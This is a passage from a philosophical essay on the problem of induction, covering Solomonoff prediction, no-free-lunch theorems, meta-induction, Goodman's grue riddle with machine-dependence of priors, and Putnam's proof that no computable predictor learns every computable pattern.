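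De Canson's own objection is that one cannot justify conditioning separately from the prior. Conditioning is conservative in that it removes whatever the new evidence excludes and otherwise keeps one's opinions as close as possible to what they were. But there is no reason to stay close to an unsupported opinion. Suppose a gambler believes, for no reason, that red usually follows black at roulette. When black comes up, conditioning requires him to expect red. It would be odd if he ought to expect red just because he was already prejudiced. De Canson finds the same dependence on the prior in a well-known argument for conditioning by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. They show that conditioning maximizes the expected accuracy of one's beliefs, but this expectation is calculated from the prior.

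A defender could retreat to a weaker rule, which forbids only the combination of having a particular prior, learning the evidence and then failing to condition. The gambler could comply by dropping his prejudice. Deductive logic similarly allows someone who can't accept a conclusion to give up a premise. But de Canson points out that the weaker rule doesn't settle what to believe after new evidence, so it can't be the rule of inference that Howson's solution needs. She is partly criticizing her own reconstruction of that solution, and Sterkenburg notes that Howson, unlike Huttegger, did not regard conditioning as a core principle of Bayesianism. Still, the weaker rule seems to demand only consistency, which Hume never denied people could achieve.

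### Does Solomonoff's prior solve the problem?

Some defenders of Solomonoff's theory claim more than a conditional justification. Sterkenburg quotes Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, as saying that a learner with the universal prior "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. He also quotes Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem".

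But the theory assumes that some computable process produces the data, and Hume's argument applies to that assumption. No one can prove it by reasoning alone, because an uncomputable source involves no contradiction. For example, a device might go through a list of programs and print 1 for each program that eventually stops and 0 for each that never does. The sequence is well defined, although no program could print all of it. An argument from experience would be circular. Even if every process that physicists have studied is computable, concluding that the next one will be too requires induction.

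Even if we assume the world is computable, the forecast about the loaf isn't justified. A computable world need not be uniform, since "bread nourishes until midnight and poisons people afterwards" is also a computable pattern. The limit on the predictor's total error depends on how complex the true process is, which is unknown, so we can never tell how much of that error is still to come. The predictor forecasts ordinary bread tomorrow because its prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and that preference also needs to be justified.

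### The no-free-lunch theorems

Machine learning has its own version of Hume's argument in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. The theorems show that if we give equal weight to every logically possible future, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2 on cases it has not yet seen, the same as tossing a coin.

Suppose, for example, that the data so far are 1, 1, 1, and a learner has to guess the next two symbols. The possible continuations are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Guessing 11 gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 symbols right in these four cases, and guessing 00 gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 right, so both guesses average one correct symbol. Using the data more cleverly can't raise this average, because the data are the same in all four cases.

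The philosopher Roger White hoped to justify induction by spreading belief evenly over all the possibilities. He suggested that induction would fail only if things were arranged in a very specific way, so failures would make up a small fraction of the possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the theorems are a problem for him because induction does no better than chance when belief is spread evenly over sequences.

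But an even spread over sequences is the prior in the middle row of the urn table, under which the past has no bearing on the future, so nothing can be learned. A critic who treats this prior as neutral has made as strong an assumption as the person who expects more white balls. The theorems also don't imply that all learners do equally well in the actual world, where someone who expects bread to nourish has so far done much better than someone who expects it to poison.

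The results also depend on how we define success. Sterkenburg, who has studied them with Peter Grünwald, notes that some sufficiently weak standards allow a free lunch. The loss bound is an example. It holds on every sequence, but it only requires a mixture to do well compared with its own hypotheses. No learner can guarantee low error on every sequence. Any method that learns successfully in some circumstances must fail in others, and its inductive bias determines which.

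### Doing as well as any method could

Even if nobody can prove that induction will succeed, it may be possible to prove that it will succeed if any method does. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed this as a "vindication" of induction. His method was to estimate an event's long-run frequency by its observed frequency so far. If the frequency of 1s in a sequence has a limit, then by definition the observed frequency must eventually get as close to that limit as we like. If there is no limit, no method can find one.

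Sterkenburg reports that the proposal was ultimately not convincing. One weakness is that someone who answers "90 per cent" for the first million observations, whatever they are, and uses the observed frequency from then on has the same guarantee. The guarantee therefore gives us no reason to prefer Reichenbach's method at any stage we are likely to reach. Another weakness is that prediction can succeed even when the observed frequency has no limit. In a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the frequency of 1s never settles, but a very short program predicts every symbol.

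Gerhard Schurz's theory of meta-induction avoids both difficulties by comparing predictions directly. A meta-inductivist watches other forecasters, gives more weight to those with better records, and combines their forecasts. Theorems from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice show that a meta-inductivist can do almost as well in the long run as the best forecaster in its pool, whichever that turns out to be.

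For logarithmic loss, the mixture already described is a forecaster of this kind. If it combines eight methods with equal starting weights, the loss bound guarantees that it never falls more than 3 bits behind the best of them, or an average of 0.003 bits per forecast over a thousand forecasts. The proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so it isn't circular. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that scientific methods have so far predicted better than their rivals, and concludes that a meta-inductivist should favour them now.

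As with any mixture, a meta-inductivist fails if every method in its pool fails. The theorem also limits only total loss, so it doesn't support the next forecast. Suppose the pool contains a meteorologist and an astrologer, and the meteorologist is ahead by 100 bits. If tomorrow the astrologer starts being right and the meteorologist starts being wrong, the meta-inductivist will keep trusting the meteorologist until the astrologer has nearly caught up. The bound allows this because the astrologer's earlier losses still count toward the astrologer's total. Schurz's argument therefore gives a reason to adopt meta-induction as a policy without giving a reason to believe tomorrow's weather forecast. This falls short of what Hume asked for, though it may be as good an answer as anyone can expect.

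Sterkenburg finds a pool of every computable method more promising than Reichenbach's original idea. But the forecaster that combines them all is uncomputable, so he concludes that there is no universal prediction method. His objection doesn't apply to small pools. Combining eight computable methods gives another computable method, and the 3-bit guarantee still holds.

### Trusting the record of the past

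All these arguments take the past data for granted. So did Hume, who began from what we remember having seen. Negarestani argues in the Glass Bead essay that defenders of induction aren't entitled to this assumption. He uses Bertrand Russell's thought experiment in which the world came into existence five minutes ago, with people who seem to remember a past that never happened. Nothing that happens now or later could disprove this, because a memory is a present state and doesn't logically require the event it seems to record.

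Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker describe a physical version of the puzzle. An observer looks at a half-deflated ball and remembers it being fully inflated. The state of the observer's nervous system is compatible with more than one state of the rest of the universe. Tracing the physics backwards from one of these states leads to an inflated ball, but tracing it back from another leads to a ball that was flat all along, in which case the memory is false.

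The definition of the ideal predictor leaves this problem out by stipulating that the predictor receives each symbol and keeps it. A real machine has only a stored record. One could give it hypotheses about how the record was produced, such as "a fault wrote the first thousand symbols all at once". But if that hypothesis and "the symbols arrived one by one" assign the same probability to the stored record and to everything that follows, no data will ever change their relative probability. What the machine believes about the past then depends on its prior, as does what it expects of the future.

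Negarestani considers this problem more serious than the one about prediction, but it seems weaker as an objection to induction in particular, because deduction also depends on memory. A mathematician on page ten of a proof relies on remembering that page two was correct. A mind that combined induction with deduction and abduction, as Negarestani recommends, would still have to trust its memory.

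### Intelligence without justification

Hume did not suggest that anyone should stop predicting. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, and he asked for the foundation of the inference only as a philosopher. He also observed that infants and animals learn from experience. A child who has been hurt by a candle flame keeps away from the next candle. Philosophers have failed to find a subtle argument that justifies this caution, so the child must have learned it without knowing one.

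No argument can justify a physicist's forecasts, and the same is true of a child's. Hume's objection applies equally to people and to the ideal predictor, so it can't identify an ability that people have and the predictor lacks. This is the best reply to anyone who uses the objection to argue that ideal Bayesian induction isn't enough for general intelligence.

Negarestani could fall back on his premise that a model of general intelligence includes a model of rationality, and object that the inductivists' model can't show its own starting point to be rational. This objection works against someone who thinks that induction is all there is to rationality. A defender of the sufficiency claim could accept the objection and claim only that the machine would do everything an intelligent being can do.

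Negarestani could also reply that the child with the candle is the wrong example, because Hume credits animals with the same kind of learning and general intelligence is supposed to be something more. An adult can examine a habit, ask whether it is worth relying on, and replace one standard of evidence with another, whereas a predictor that only conditions on evidence never revises its prior in this way. This reply is more serious because the predictor might lack that ability. But Hume's argument doesn't support it. An adult who examines the habit of trusting bread and decides to keep it has no better proof than the child that the next loaf will nourish. To show that the predictor is less intelligent, Negarestani would need a problem that people solve by revising their standards and that no fixed prior could handle.

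## Goodman's question of which patterns to extend

Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that assuming it will still doesn't produce a forecast. The future could resemble the past in many respects, and resemblance in some rules out resemblance in others.

Goodman compared two inferences. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that the other men in the room are third sons. Both inferences have the same form (one A is B, so other As are B), so a rule that depends only on form must accept both or reject both. Goodman called a property projectible if we may extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. His "new riddle of induction"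 is the problem of saying which properties are projectible.

Goodman worried less about the old riddle of how to justify induction. Burke's *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction* reports Goodman's view that we can't justify induction without using inductive arguments, but we can't justify deduction without using deduction either, so we shouldn't ask for anything better.

### Green and grue

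Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show how many patterns fit the same evidence. Given some future time t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue.

Suppose that t has not yet arrived and that people have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. By definition, all thousand are also grue, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are green, the first one examined after t will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

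Under Goodman's definition, a grue emerald doesn't have to change from green to blue at t, although many retellings describe it as doing so. In a world where all emeralds are grue, every stone can keep one colour for ever, with the green ones being those examined before t. The objection that stones don't change colour without a cause therefore doesn't apply to his argument. He later discussed a version in which "grue" applies to momentary stages of objects, so that a lasting object would have to change colour to stay grue, and commented that "basically the same riddle arises".

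The trick also works with other predicates. Goodman's "grund" applies to green things examined up to t and to round things not examined by then. All the emeralds so far have been grund, and if that continues, the next ones will be round. His "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All the emeroses so far have been green, so perhaps later roses will be green. With enough freedom to define predicates, the same thousand emeralds can support any prediction.

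Many people first object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. He used a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" and "blue".

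| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green things are | grue | bleen |
| Blue things are | bleen | grue |

The definitions are perfectly symmetrical, so nothing in their logical form makes green the simpler property.

Another difference between the two vocabularies is that a person can tell whether a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue, they also have to know whether t has passed. This seems to be a real difference, but it depends on having eyes like ours, and it doesn't show that the properties our eyes detect are the ones that will continue.

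The symmetry is also harder to maintain given the rest of science. Emeralds are green because traces of elements such as chromium absorb some wavelengths more than others. Someone who expects blue emeralds after t must either make an exception to this explanation or rewrite optics and chemistry in grue-like terms as well. If they rewrite everything consistently, their "all emeralds are grue" may describe the same facts as our "all emeralds are green". This is a good reply for a working scientist, but it doesn't help the ideal predictor much, because the predictor starts with no science and receives only a string of symbols.

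### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own answer was that green is projectible because people have projected it. They have used the word "green", and other words for the same class of things, in many successful predictions, and they have hardly ever used "grue". He called this record of use a predicate's entrenchment. When two conflicting generalizations both fit the evidence, we should reject the one whose predicates are much less entrenched.

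Goodman thought a new scientific term can inherit entrenchment from related terms that people already use, so new words aren't always suspect. He was trying to state the rule that people follow when they make inductions they regard as good, not to prove that entrenched predicates will go on working. He thought we justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other.

Goodman's rule is plausible as a description of practice, but it makes the correct induction depend on the history of a language. If our ancestors had projected "grue" instead of "green", they would have made the same number of successful predictions up to now, and under Goodman's rule we should now expect blue emeralds. The rule also can't guide a predictor that has no language and no past before its first symbol.

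The main rival answer is that green things have something in common in nature and grue things don't. W. V. Quine argued in the 1960s that people and animals are born with standards of similarity by which a green thing is more like another green thing than a blue one. He thought natural selection explained why these standards match the kinds that exist in nature, since creatures that generalized badly tended to die young. David Lewis later held that some properties are natural regardless of what anyone thinks, and that things that share a natural property are really alike.

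If there are natural properties, there is a right answer about which patterns to extend, and it doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. But we still have to find out which properties are natural. Natural selection can't settle this for grue, because it has operated only before t. An animal whose standards of similarity switched at t would have found the same food and avoided the same predators as one whose standards did not. So natural kinds might explain why our inductions keep succeeding, if they do, without giving us evidence that they will.

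### The riddle as a choice of machine

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) locates Goodman's riddle in the Bayesian prior. The hypotheses with positive weight represent the patterns the predictor treats as projectible, and the prior excludes all others from the outset. If a Bayesian gives the grue hypothesis zero weight, that hypothesis can never lead them to expect a blue emerald.

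However, the universal approach can't exclude grue in this way. Suppose we record emeralds in the order we examine them, writing 0 for green and 1 for blue. "All emeralds are green" becomes "all 0", and "all emeralds are grue" becomes "0 until t, then 1". A short program can print each sequence, so both have positive weight under every Solomonoff prior. The forecast depends on how much weight each has, which depends on the universal machine.

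The following table compares two machines. The program lengths are invented, but a gap of 20 bits is reasonable, because writing an arbitrary number t below about a million into a program takes about 20 bits.

| | "All 0" | "0 until t, then 1" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 10 bits | 30 bits | about a million to one for "all 0" |
| Gruesome machine | 30 bits | 10 bits | about a million to one for the switch |

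Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit difference in length makes the odds 2²⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. One could build the gruesome machine by swapping the two programs on the ordinary one, so that the 10-bit string that printed 0s forever now prints the sequence with the switch, and the longer string prints 0s forever. The new machine can still run every program, so it is still universal.

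No observation before t changes either set of odds. Both hypotheses give each 0 a probability of 1, so conditioning multiplies both weights by the same number. After a hundred thousand green emeralds, the predictor with the ordinary machine still favours green at t by about a million to one, and the predictor with the gruesome machine still favours blue by the same margin. These figures ignore all other hypotheses. Both predictors have seen the same data, conditioned correctly and given shorter programs more weight.

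Changing how we record the data has the same effect as changing the machine. We can keep the ordinary machine but write 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for a bleen one. If all emeralds are green, the record then contains 0s until t and 1s afterwards, which takes 30 bits. The grue hypothesis becomes "all 0", which takes 10. So whoever decides how to turn observations into symbols has already made part of the choice Goodman asked about.

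### The invariance theorem

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach usually respond that changing the universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, a result known as the invariance theorem. If a translator program of c bits makes machine V behave like machine U, then V can print any string x from the translator followed by U's shortest program for x. So

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

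where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines. The same argument works in the other direction with a different translator. For the Solomonoff priors, it follows that V gives every string at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that U gives it.

The constant c doesn't depend on x, which makes the theorem useful for long strings. If c is 1,000 bits and a string's shortest program is a billion bits long, the choice of machine hardly affects the string's complexity. But the theorem puts no upper limit on c. It holds for the ordinary and gruesome machines in the table with any translators of at least 20 bits, and 20 bits are enough to reverse the odds completely. It would be just as easy to construct two machines that differed by a thousand bits, or a billion.

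Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer data, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero, but if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Goodman's riddle concerns the second situation, since we have a finite record of emeralds and have to decide what to expect next. Andrei Kolmogorov described his own result quite cautiously, writing in a passage Sterkenburg quotes that the theory of algorithms lets us "limit this arbitrariness" and define a complexity that is "almost invariant".

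### Convergence in the long run

A related reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. If a computable process produces the data, every Solomonoff predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one, so any two such predictors come to agree.

The loss bound shows how quickly this must happen in the example. Suppose all emeralds are green. The gruesome machine has a 30-bit program for "all 0", so the predictor can lose at most 30 bits in total, however many emeralds people examine. It loses about 20 of those bits at t, because it gives a green emerald a probability of about one in a million. A second mistake of that size would exceed the bound. Even if the predictor spreads its errors out, it can guess wrongly at most 30 times, since it loses at least one bit with each wrong guess.

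This limits the riddle's force. A critic can always describe another grue-like predicate with a later t, but no single universal machine can make its predictor wrongly favor all of them. On any given machine, the predictor will have made nearly all its mistakes after some amount of data. But that amount depends on the machine, and however much data has been seen, there is some machine whose predictor is about to make a very confident mistake. If "all 0" takes a thousand bits on some machine, the bound allows a thousand wrong guesses, which may be too many for practical use.

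Convergence also comes too late to help with the forecast for t. Before t, the two predictors agree because they both expect each new emerald to be green. But on the day before t, they still disagree about the emerald at t as strongly as they did at the start, so their agreement so far is no evidence that they have converged.

The claim that all Solomonoff priors converge also has exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. If a computable process produces the data, such sequences have probability zero. Computable approximations to the priors have no such guarantee, and two of them can disagree indefinitely even about data from a computable process.

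Past data can correct some biases, though. Suppose that each of the first 2²⁰ possible dates has its own 30-bit program for a switch on that date. Together these programs have the same weight as a single 10-bit program for "all 0". Before any data arrive, a predictor that considered only these hypotheses would give a switch during that period a probability of one half. Each date that passes without a switch rules out one program, and after half the dates have passed, "all 0" has twice the combined weight of those that remain. So a predictor can learn not to expect a switch if its bias is spread over many dates. But if its machine favours one particular date, data from before that date can't correct the bias.

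### Is there a natural machine?

If the choice of machine matters, perhaps we should avoid strange ones. In every common programming language, a loop that prints 0 forever is shorter than a program that also counts to t and then prints 1. The gruesome machine seems to have been designed to cause trouble, so it would be reasonable to exclude it.

Rathmanner and Hutter consider whether some universal machines are more natural than others but don't reach a firm conclusion. "Natural" is hard to define here without relying on the preferences we are trying to justify. The people who designed our programming languages already thought that repeating 0 was simpler than switching, so the agreement among those languages partly reflects their designers' shared views. Choosing the machine with the fewest parts raises the same problem, because the number of parts depends on how we describe the machine.

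In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the natural universal machines on the assumption that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to simulate. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, and the natural ones would be those that turned up most often in the long run. He proved that when all machines are included, these frequencies never settle to a stable distribution. Sterkenburg quotes his conclusion that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". A smaller set of machines can have a stable distribution, but then one has to justify the choice of set.

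Eray Özkural, a computer scientist, has proposed that physics could determine which machine to use. In his approach, a message's complexity depends on the physical resources needed to produce it rather than on an arbitrary programming language. A device that prints the same symbol repeatedly presumably needs fewer resources than one that uses a clock to change its behaviour at t, so grue would be more complex than green.

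This has an advantage over an appeal to taste because we can measure physical resources. But the proposal relies on physical laws, which people discovered by induction. A version of physics that changes at t fits every experiment so far, and under that version a different device might use the fewest resources. The ranking of two messages could also depend on which resource we count. Özkural considers versions based on energy and on action, a quantity in physics that combines energy and time. Finally, we would need a reason to think that patterns that take fewer resources to produce are also more likely to occur. That may well be true of our universe, but if so, we learned it from data.

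Solomonoff wrote in 2009 that he had long considered the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and had looked for an objective machine. He eventually came to regard the choice of machine as a way to give the predictor prior information, and accepted that it was subjective. Sterkenburg compares him with Carnap, who first proposed a single measure of confirmation and within a few years replaced it with a family of them.

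A theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013 supports Solomonoff's later view. It concerns effective hypotheses, the slightly widened class that the Solomonoff prior requires. A program can approximate the probabilities of these hypotheses from below with better and better estimates, though it need not show how close the estimates are. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that every predictor defined by feeding random bits to a universal machine is also a Bayesian mixture of all the effective hypotheses, with weights that can be approximated in the same way. Conversely, every such mixture comes from some universal machine. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior of this kind, so describing the prior in terms of programs doesn't narrow the choice.

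### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If we could use Solomonoff's theory to show that this preference leads to true predictions, we would have at least a partial answer to Goodman, because we could defend the ordinary machine as the one that measures simplicity properly.

Rathmanner and Hutter present the universal prior as a compromise between Occam and the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations. The prior keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi go further in their textbook, saying that Kolmogorov complexity provides an "objective and absolute definition" of simplicity and that compression is "almost always the best strategy" for prediction.

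Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument behind such statements from two premises. The first is that the Solomonoff predictors favour simple data, meaning data that short programs can produce. The second is that they are reliable, because their forecasts converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case. It seems to follow that favouring simplicity makes a predictor reliable. He then uses the 2013 theorem to translate each step into Bayesian terms.

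| | In terms of simplicity | In Bayesian terms |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Solomonoff predictors favour data with short programs. | They assume that an effective process produces the data. |
| Second premise | They are reliable in essentially every case. | They are reliable if an effective process produces the data. |
| Conclusion | Predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case. | Predictors that assume an effective process are reliable if there is one. |

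The conclusion on the left is surprising and useful. The one on the right is an example of a general fact about Bayesian predictors, that their forecasts become correct if the truth is on their list of hypotheses. The phrase "essentially every case" leaves out the assumption that the source is effective. With that assumption stated, the argument shows only that the predictor does well in the circumstances it was built for.

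Sterkenburg translates the first premise from favouring short programs into assuming that some program exists, because the argument applies to the Solomonoff predictors for all universal machines at once. Favouring short programs seems to involve more than that assumption, but a suitable machine can make any finite string as simple as one likes, so the predictors have no common preference about finite data. They do share a preference for infinite sequences that fit some effective hypothesis. One may call this a preference for simplicity, but then any assumption that rules out some possibilities would count as one.

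Sterkenburg's objection about biased coins applies here too. Suppose the coin that supplies the program's bits lands on 0 three-quarters of the time. A 10-bit program of all 1s then has a weight of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A 40-bit program of all 0s has a weight of (3/4)⁴⁰, or about one in a hundred thousand, so the longer program has about ten times the weight. Yet all the universal machines that use this coin, taken together, give exactly the same set of predictors as those that use a fair one. The same predictor therefore has one description in which short programs get more weight and another in which they needn't, and its forecasts are the same under both.

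More generally, because probabilities correspond to code lengths, every predictor gives higher probability to data that are shorter in some code. The one that predicts blue emeralds also follows Occam's razor if simplicity is measured in the gruesome machine's code. Telling someone to prefer simple hypotheses therefore gives them no guidance unless we also specify the code.

Defenders could reply that the main attraction of simplicity was always its loss bounds, not convergence. Each predictor uses one particular universal machine. On an ordinary machine, short programs get more weight, so the loss bound is lower for the sources they describe. If emeralds are all green, the predictor with the ordinary machine loses at most 10 bits, whereas the one with the gruesome machine may lose 30. No prior can offer a low bound for every source, so it makes sense to favour the simple ones, since simple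 laws have done well in science.

I think this is the best answer available, and it explains why engineers build learning systems that favour simplicity.

But this answer assumes that the world is simple by the ordinary machine's measure, and the evidence for that comes from the past. Someone with the gruesome machine could cite the same successes, since every law that has worked so far has a gruesome counterpart that has worked equally well. The answer is therefore a good reason to favour simplicity for anyone who already expects the familiar kind to continue.

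Sterkenburg suggested saving part of the theory by treating the hypotheses as rival prediction methods and including every effective method, not only the computable ones. The predictor that combines them all seemed to be effective too, which would make it one of the methods people could use. Even so, this would support including every method but would give no reason to favour the simple ones.

Each of the combined predictor's forecasts is one probability divided by another. A program can approach both probabilities from below, but its estimate of the forecast can fall when its estimate of the denominator rises. Sterkenburg later proved that no other program can approach all the forecasts from below either. The combined predictor is therefore not effective in the required sense, so it falls outside the set of methods that people could use.

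### Concepts from elsewhere, or only a bias?

Negarestani holds that general intelligence requires a grasp of concepts as well as induction. Goodman's riddle might seem to support him, because it shows that data and Bayes' rule don't determine whether to classify emeralds as green or grue, so something else has to supply the classification.

The ideal predictor's preference for some patterns over others comes from the universal machine and the coding of the data. This preference is an inductive bias, and a designer can provide it without giving the predictor a list of concepts. In the example, exchanging two programs accounts for the whole difference between expecting green and expecting blue. A designer who picks an ordinary programming language will get a predictor that expects green emeralds, even without considering Goodman's question.

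People need a bias of this kind too. Quine thought they inherit much of it, and Goodman thought they acquire much of it with their language. A child can't choose "green" over "grue" on the evidence, because no evidence available before t could favour one over the other. An adult who has read Goodman and still expects emeralds to be green has no further evidence. The riddle therefore doesn't identify an ability that people have and a predictor with a suitable prior lacks.

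Goodman's question counts against a strict reading of the claim that ideal Bayesian induction is enough for general intelligence. Two predictors can both satisfy the definition of ideal Bayesian induction, see the same thousand emeralds, and give million-to-one odds on opposite forecasts. At most one of them will be useful when t arrives. A defender of the claim has to say that general intelligence requires ideal induction with a good prior, and the theory doesn't specify which priors are good.

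How much this concession matters depends on how much the prior has to contain. If an ordinary programming language is enough, the addition is small, and it seems fair to credit induction with the rest. But if the prior must already include most of physics and common sense for the predictor to learn at a useful speed, whoever writes the prior does much of the intelligent work. Goodman's argument doesn't distinguish between these cases. Sterkenburg draws a practical lesson that applies to both, which is that people who build learning systems should work out what biases their methods have and which kinds of data those biases suit.

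## Putnam's proof that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern

A good prior is useful only if something can calculate the forecasts that follow from it. In "'Degree of Confirmation' and Inductive Logic" (1963), a paper on Carnap, Hilary Putnam proved that no program can calculate the forecasts of a universal predictor, meaning one that learns every computable pattern. His proof bears on whether such a predictor can be built.

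### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam considered objects in a fixed order, each of which either has some property or lacks it. If we write 1 for the objects that have it and 0 for the others, the problem becomes one of predicting a binary sequence. A computable pattern is a sequence that some program prints. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam set an inductive method two conditions, which come to this:

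- Learning: whenever the data follow a computable pattern, the method eventually gives the pattern's next symbol a probability above 1/2, and goes on doing so.
- Computability: some program calculates the method's forecasts.

The learning condition comes from Carnap's aim of reconstructing how people reason from evidence. Putnam thought that people's actual methods would eventually discover any computable pattern. The computability condition is meant to be very weak. It excludes only rules that no program could follow, however much time and memory it had.

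Putnam's own version of the computability condition was weaker still. It required only that one can calculate how many favourable cases would be enough to change the method's prediction. Negarestani's Glass Bead essay gives the example of a run of emeralds in which the first eight are not green. One must be able to calculate a number, perhaps ten million, such that after that many green emeralds in a row, the method gives the next one a better than even chance of being green. Later writers mostly use the simpler condition, which makes the proof shorter.

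### The proof, and a sequence that defeats Laplace's rule

For any computable predictor, we can write a second program that runs the predictor on the data so far and never prints the symbol the predictor favours. It prints 0 if the predictor assigns 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and prints 1 otherwise. It then adds this symbol to the data and repeats.

The second program never gets stuck, because the predictor always produces a forecast. The sequence the program prints is therefore a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the next symbol of this sequence a probability above 1/2, so it fails the learning condition. The argument works for any computable predictor, so no predictor meets both conditions.

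Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a number that differs from the first number on a list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. A program may be able to calculate a forecast only to within, say, 0.01, so it can't always determine whether the forecast is exactly 1/2. It may therefore choose the wrong symbol when the two are almost equally probable, but the predictor still never gives the actual symbol a probability above 0.51.

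Laplace's rule for the balls in the urn, which is Carnap's method with k = 1, is a simple example. After n symbols, it assigns a probability of (ones + 1)/(n + 2) to the next symbol being a 1, where "ones" is the number of 1s so far.

| Data so far | Forecast for a 1 | Symbol printed | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
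| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The rule misses this easy pattern because it counts symbols and ignores their order. After a hundred symbols it has lost about 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits lost by forecasting 1/2 every time.

We can easily repair this particular fault by giving half the prior weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 0". The new predictor learns the alternating sequence at once, but it is also computable, so another sequence defeats it. It first gives 0 a probability of 3/4, so the opposing program prints 1. That refutes the new hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and keeps alternating forever. We could add a hypothesis for this sequence too, but as long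 as the predictor remained computable, the opposing program would still produce a sequence it can't learn.

Putnam's original construction differs slightly. The opposing program prints 0s until the predictor gives another 0 a probability above 1/2, then prints a single 1 and repeats the process. For Laplace's rule this produces the same alternating sequence. The advantage is that the program only has to detect eventually that a forecast has passed 1/2, without computing the forecast exactly.

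### Is every computable pattern worth learning?

Carnap replied that the learning condition is too strong. One of Putnam's examples was a law under which red things occupy the prime-numbered positions. Carnap wrote that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law, and proposed to count only what he called laws of finite span. Under a law of finite span, the probability of the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols just before it. The alternating sequence follows such a law because each symbol depends only on the previous one, but the law about primes is excluded because it depends on the position in the sequence.

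If we accept this restriction, the conflict disappears. A computable predictor can average over laws in which the next symbol depends on the previous one, two, three or more symbols. This predictor will learn any strict law of finite span, so the sequence that defeats it has to break the restriction.

Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, and that any adequate reconstruction of them must be able to do so too. He seems to be right, since someone who saw red at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and nowhere else would soon suspect the law, however odd they found it. A defender of the sufficiency claim has a further reason to reject Carnap's response. Hutter's example of a sequence that takes intelligence to predict was the digits of π, which no strict law of finite span produces because they never start to repeat.

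Carnap also pointed out that Putnam's difficulties did not apply to his published systems, because these assumed no order among the objects. But he accepted that a fuller system would have to take order into account. Sterkenburg argues that, for such a system, Carnap should have agreed that a method is too weak if it cannot learn that position matters.

### Admitting programs that may never answer

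The mixture over all computable measures satisfies the learning condition, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. A program that calculated the mixture would need a list of hypotheses that covers every computable measure and contains only programs that always give an answer. But some programs run forever without answering, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance.

A diagonal argument shows why there is no such list. Consider programs that take a whole number and return a whole number. Suppose another program could list exactly those that answer for every input. We could then write a new program that, given n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program always answers, so it must be on the list, say in place 50. But given 50, it returns one more than the 50th program does, which is a contradiction because it is the 50th program.

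If the list can also include programs that may never finish, we can easily produce it by going through every possible program in order. The new program still has a place on the list, say 80. Given the number 80, it has to run itself and add 1 to the result, so it never finishes. There is no longer a contradiction, because it gives no result. The wider class can therefore contain a universal program, which can imitate every program in the class, including itself.

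Solomonoff and Levin's approach does the same with probabilities. It admits every machine that reads random bits and prints symbols, including machines that may stop printing. Suppose a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints 0s forever, and if it is 1, the machine prints a single 0 and then nothing more. Its output is certain to begin with 0, but it begins with 00 only half the time and never begins with 01. The probabilities of 00 and 01 therefore add up to 1/2, although the probability of 0 is 1. A function that allows such a shortfall is called a semi-measure.

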